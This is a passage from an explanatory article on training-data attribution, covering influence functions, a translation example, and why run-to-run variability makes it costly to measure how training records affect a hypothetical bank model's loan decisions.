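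Influence functions can find examples that share no wording with the output. In another of the survey's cases, a model translated an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, and the influential text was a bilingual article about a pop star. The article could plausibly have helped the model learn to translate, but if the model had mistranslated a particular word, the article would not help explain why.

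Both methods require the training data, which most outsiders don't have. Developers have it, but random variation between training runs can hide the effect they want to measure. Suppose that removing a group of records lowers an applicant's score by 0.02 on average, while retraining with a different random order typically moves it by 0.1 in either direction. To measure the smaller effect with a margin of about 0.01, a developer would need to train roughly 200 models with the records and 200 without them. The survey lists this variability among the unsolved problems, along with approximation errors that accumulate during training and the memory needed for the largest models. One recent approach, distributional training-data attribution, estimates how the data change the whole range of models that training could have produced. The bank would then learn how often such training leads to a refusal,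 but the applicant was refused by one particular model from that range.
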